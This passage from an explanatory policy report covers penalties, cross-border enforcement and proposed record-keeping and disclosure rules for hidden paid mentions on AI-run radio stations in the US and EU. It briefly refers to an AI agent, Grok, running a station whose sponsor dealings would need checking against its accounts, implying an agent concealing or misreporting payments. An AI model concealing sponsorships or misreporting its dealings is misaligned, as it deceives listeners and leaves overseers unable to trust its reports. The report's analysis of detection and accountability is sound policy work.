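| FTC maximum, if a penalty route applies | 131 × $53,088 | $6,954,528 |

The FTC penalty would depend on what the operator knew and what the host said. Recommending the app without disclosing the payment breaks section 5 but probably not the testimonials rule. If the host also claimed to have doubled its own savings with the app, the rule might apply.

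Even the FCC's base penalty is more than a thousand times the $505 that Grok's station earned in its first weeks with an audience. It is also slightly more than Townsquare paid for a year and a half of hidden political programming on two stations, so it would be hard to defend as a penalty for plugs worth a dollar.

Both agencies consider the offender's ability to pay when setting fines. The FCC has generally regarded fines of roughly 2 to 8 percent of a small broadcaster's gross revenue as affordable. Eight percent of $505 is $40. But the FCC looks at the licensee's revenue, so a large radio group could not claim inability to pay on the grounds that one AI-run station was unprofitable. A bad record can also raise the fine. The base amount for Cumulus's 26 omissions would have been $104,000, but the FCC proposed $233,000 for those omissions and the late reporting.

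The fines are large enough to deter a solvent owner from hidden deals if there is a reasonable chance of having to pay them. The mattress shop's 28 mentions carry a base fine of $112,000, so the owner would lose money on the $600 deal, on average, if the chance of paying that fine were more than about 1 in 187. Better detection would therefore do more good than higher fines. Neither works well against a shell company with $500 in its account, because it cannot pay more than that.

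### Fines and cooperation in Europe

In Germany, a competitor or a consumer association is more likely to expose a hidden sponsor, and either can go to court without waiting for a regulator. They usually begin with a warning letter asking the company to stop and to agree to pay a contractual penalty if it repeats the violation. If it refuses, they can seek an injunction, as the consumer association did in the Hamm chatbot case. Disobeying the injunction can cost the company up to €250,000 per breach. Media regulators can also fine broadcasters up to €500,000 for surreptitious advertising.

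National authorities also search for violations together. For a "sweep" published in February 2024, authorities in 22 EU countries, Norway and Iceland examined the posts of 576 influencers. Of these, 97 percent posted commercial content, but only 20 percent systematically disclosed it. The authorities chose whom to examine, so these figures may not describe influencers in general. They marked 358, about 62 percent, for further investigation. The European Commission does not appear to have published a total for any resulting fines. It used the findings in its 2024 review of consumer law, which led to the proposed Digital Fairness Act.

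When national authorities act together against an unfair commercial practice that affects consumers in several countries, EU law requires the maximum fine to be at least 4 percent of the trader's annual turnover in those countries. If no turnover figures are available, the maximum must be at least €2 million. For a trader with a total turnover of €500, 4 percent would be €20, but if the same trader kept no accounts, the limit would be €2 million. Countries can set higher limits, and Germany allows fines of up to €50,000 for smaller traders in these joint cases.

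Under the EU's consumer cooperation rules, an authority can ask its counterpart in another member state for information, and the answer is normally due within 30 days. It can also ask the other authority to stop an infringement, which should normally take no more than six months. If nothing else works and consumers face serious harm, authorities can have online content removed, access to a site restricted or a domain name deleted. An Estonian web station that broadcasts hidden advertising to Germans could therefore face action in Estonia at the request of a German authority.

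A German court can rule against a station in San Francisco, but collecting the money in California would require another proceeding. Authorities may have more success pursuing a sponsor in Germany or the platform that carries the stream. The FTC can share evidence with foreign consumer agencies and help them under the US SAFE WEB Act, which will expire in September 2027 unless Congress extends it.

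The AI Act has larger fines for breaches of Article 50, which requires AI labels but does not require broadcasters to disclose payments. The fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and for small companies the limit is the lower of the two figures.

### Proposals for logs, sponsor records and responsible people

One reform would require operators to keep the records the matching check needs: the audio, the agent's correspondence about deals, and the payments. At 64 kilobits per second, 90 days of speech and music take about 62 gigabytes, which would cost about $1.25 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte per month. Fifteen minutes of a person's time each day, at $20 an hour, would cost $150 a month, more than half of what Grok's station was earning.

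Logs also contain listeners' telephone calls and messages. A rule could limit this intrusion by letting operators delete recordings after 90 days unless someone complains, and requiring them to keep only correspondence about money for longer. The AI Act already requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but an AI radio presenter is not ordinarily a high-risk system.

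The free-speech objection in the United States is stronger for web stations than for licensed ones. In *McConnell v. FEC* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring broadcasters to keep public records of requests for political airtime. But in *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), a federal appeals court blocked Maryland from requiring online news publishers to disclose who bought political advertisements and to keep records for state inspection. The court worried about government supervision of the press and about publishers refusing the advertisements to avoid the paperwork.

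A law confined to commercial sponsors would have a better chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising to prevent deception, as long as they are not unduly burdensome. A requirement to keep records of every conversation an agent has with its listeners would be harder to justify than one that covered only its invoices.

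Another option is a machine-readable list of sponsors that anyone could compare with the stream. Each entry would give the payer's legal name, the brand, what the payer provided, and the times of the paid mentions. Researchers and competitors could then run part of the matching check themselves. Sponsors might not want rivals to know how much they paid, so the list could give a range.

An agent could produce such a list automatically, but Grok would presumably have put xAI on it, so someone would need to check the list against the accounts before publishing it. An operator could also leave out a hidden deal, but a false entry or omission would give a regulator something specific to prove.

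Since October 2025, EU rules on political advertising have required publishers to attach detailed information about the sponsor and keep records for seven years. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than comply. A similar burden could lead small stations to stop selling airtime, so it makes more sense to require a public list only from stations above a certain revenue or audience size. Private logs would be cheap enough to require from everyone who lets an agent accept money.

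A third possibility is to require each station to name a person who is responsible for it. Germany already has such a rule for online services with journalistic and editorial content, which may include podcasts. The person must live in Germany and be someone whom the courts can prosecute without restriction, so an AI agent does not qualify. Naming a person gives listeners someone to complain to and regulators someone to write to. The requirement would also make it harder to leave an agent running with nobody in charge.

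The named person could become a scapegoat with no access to the agent. A sensible rule would give that person the power to read the agent's correspondence and switch it off. The company should remain liable for an honest mistake, as under the iHeartMedia settlement, which does not make the compliance officer personally liable for the company's conduct.

Publishing the name could endanger a dissident or expose a critic to harassment. The US Supreme Court considered the risk of retaliation when it struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). The rule could instead cover only stations that sell airtime. It could also let the operator give the name to its payment company, which would disclose it on a valid legal demand. Payment companies already have to identify many of their customers. An operator who wanted to hide could still use cryptocurrency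 or a borrowed identity, but would find it harder to sell advertising to ordinary businesses.
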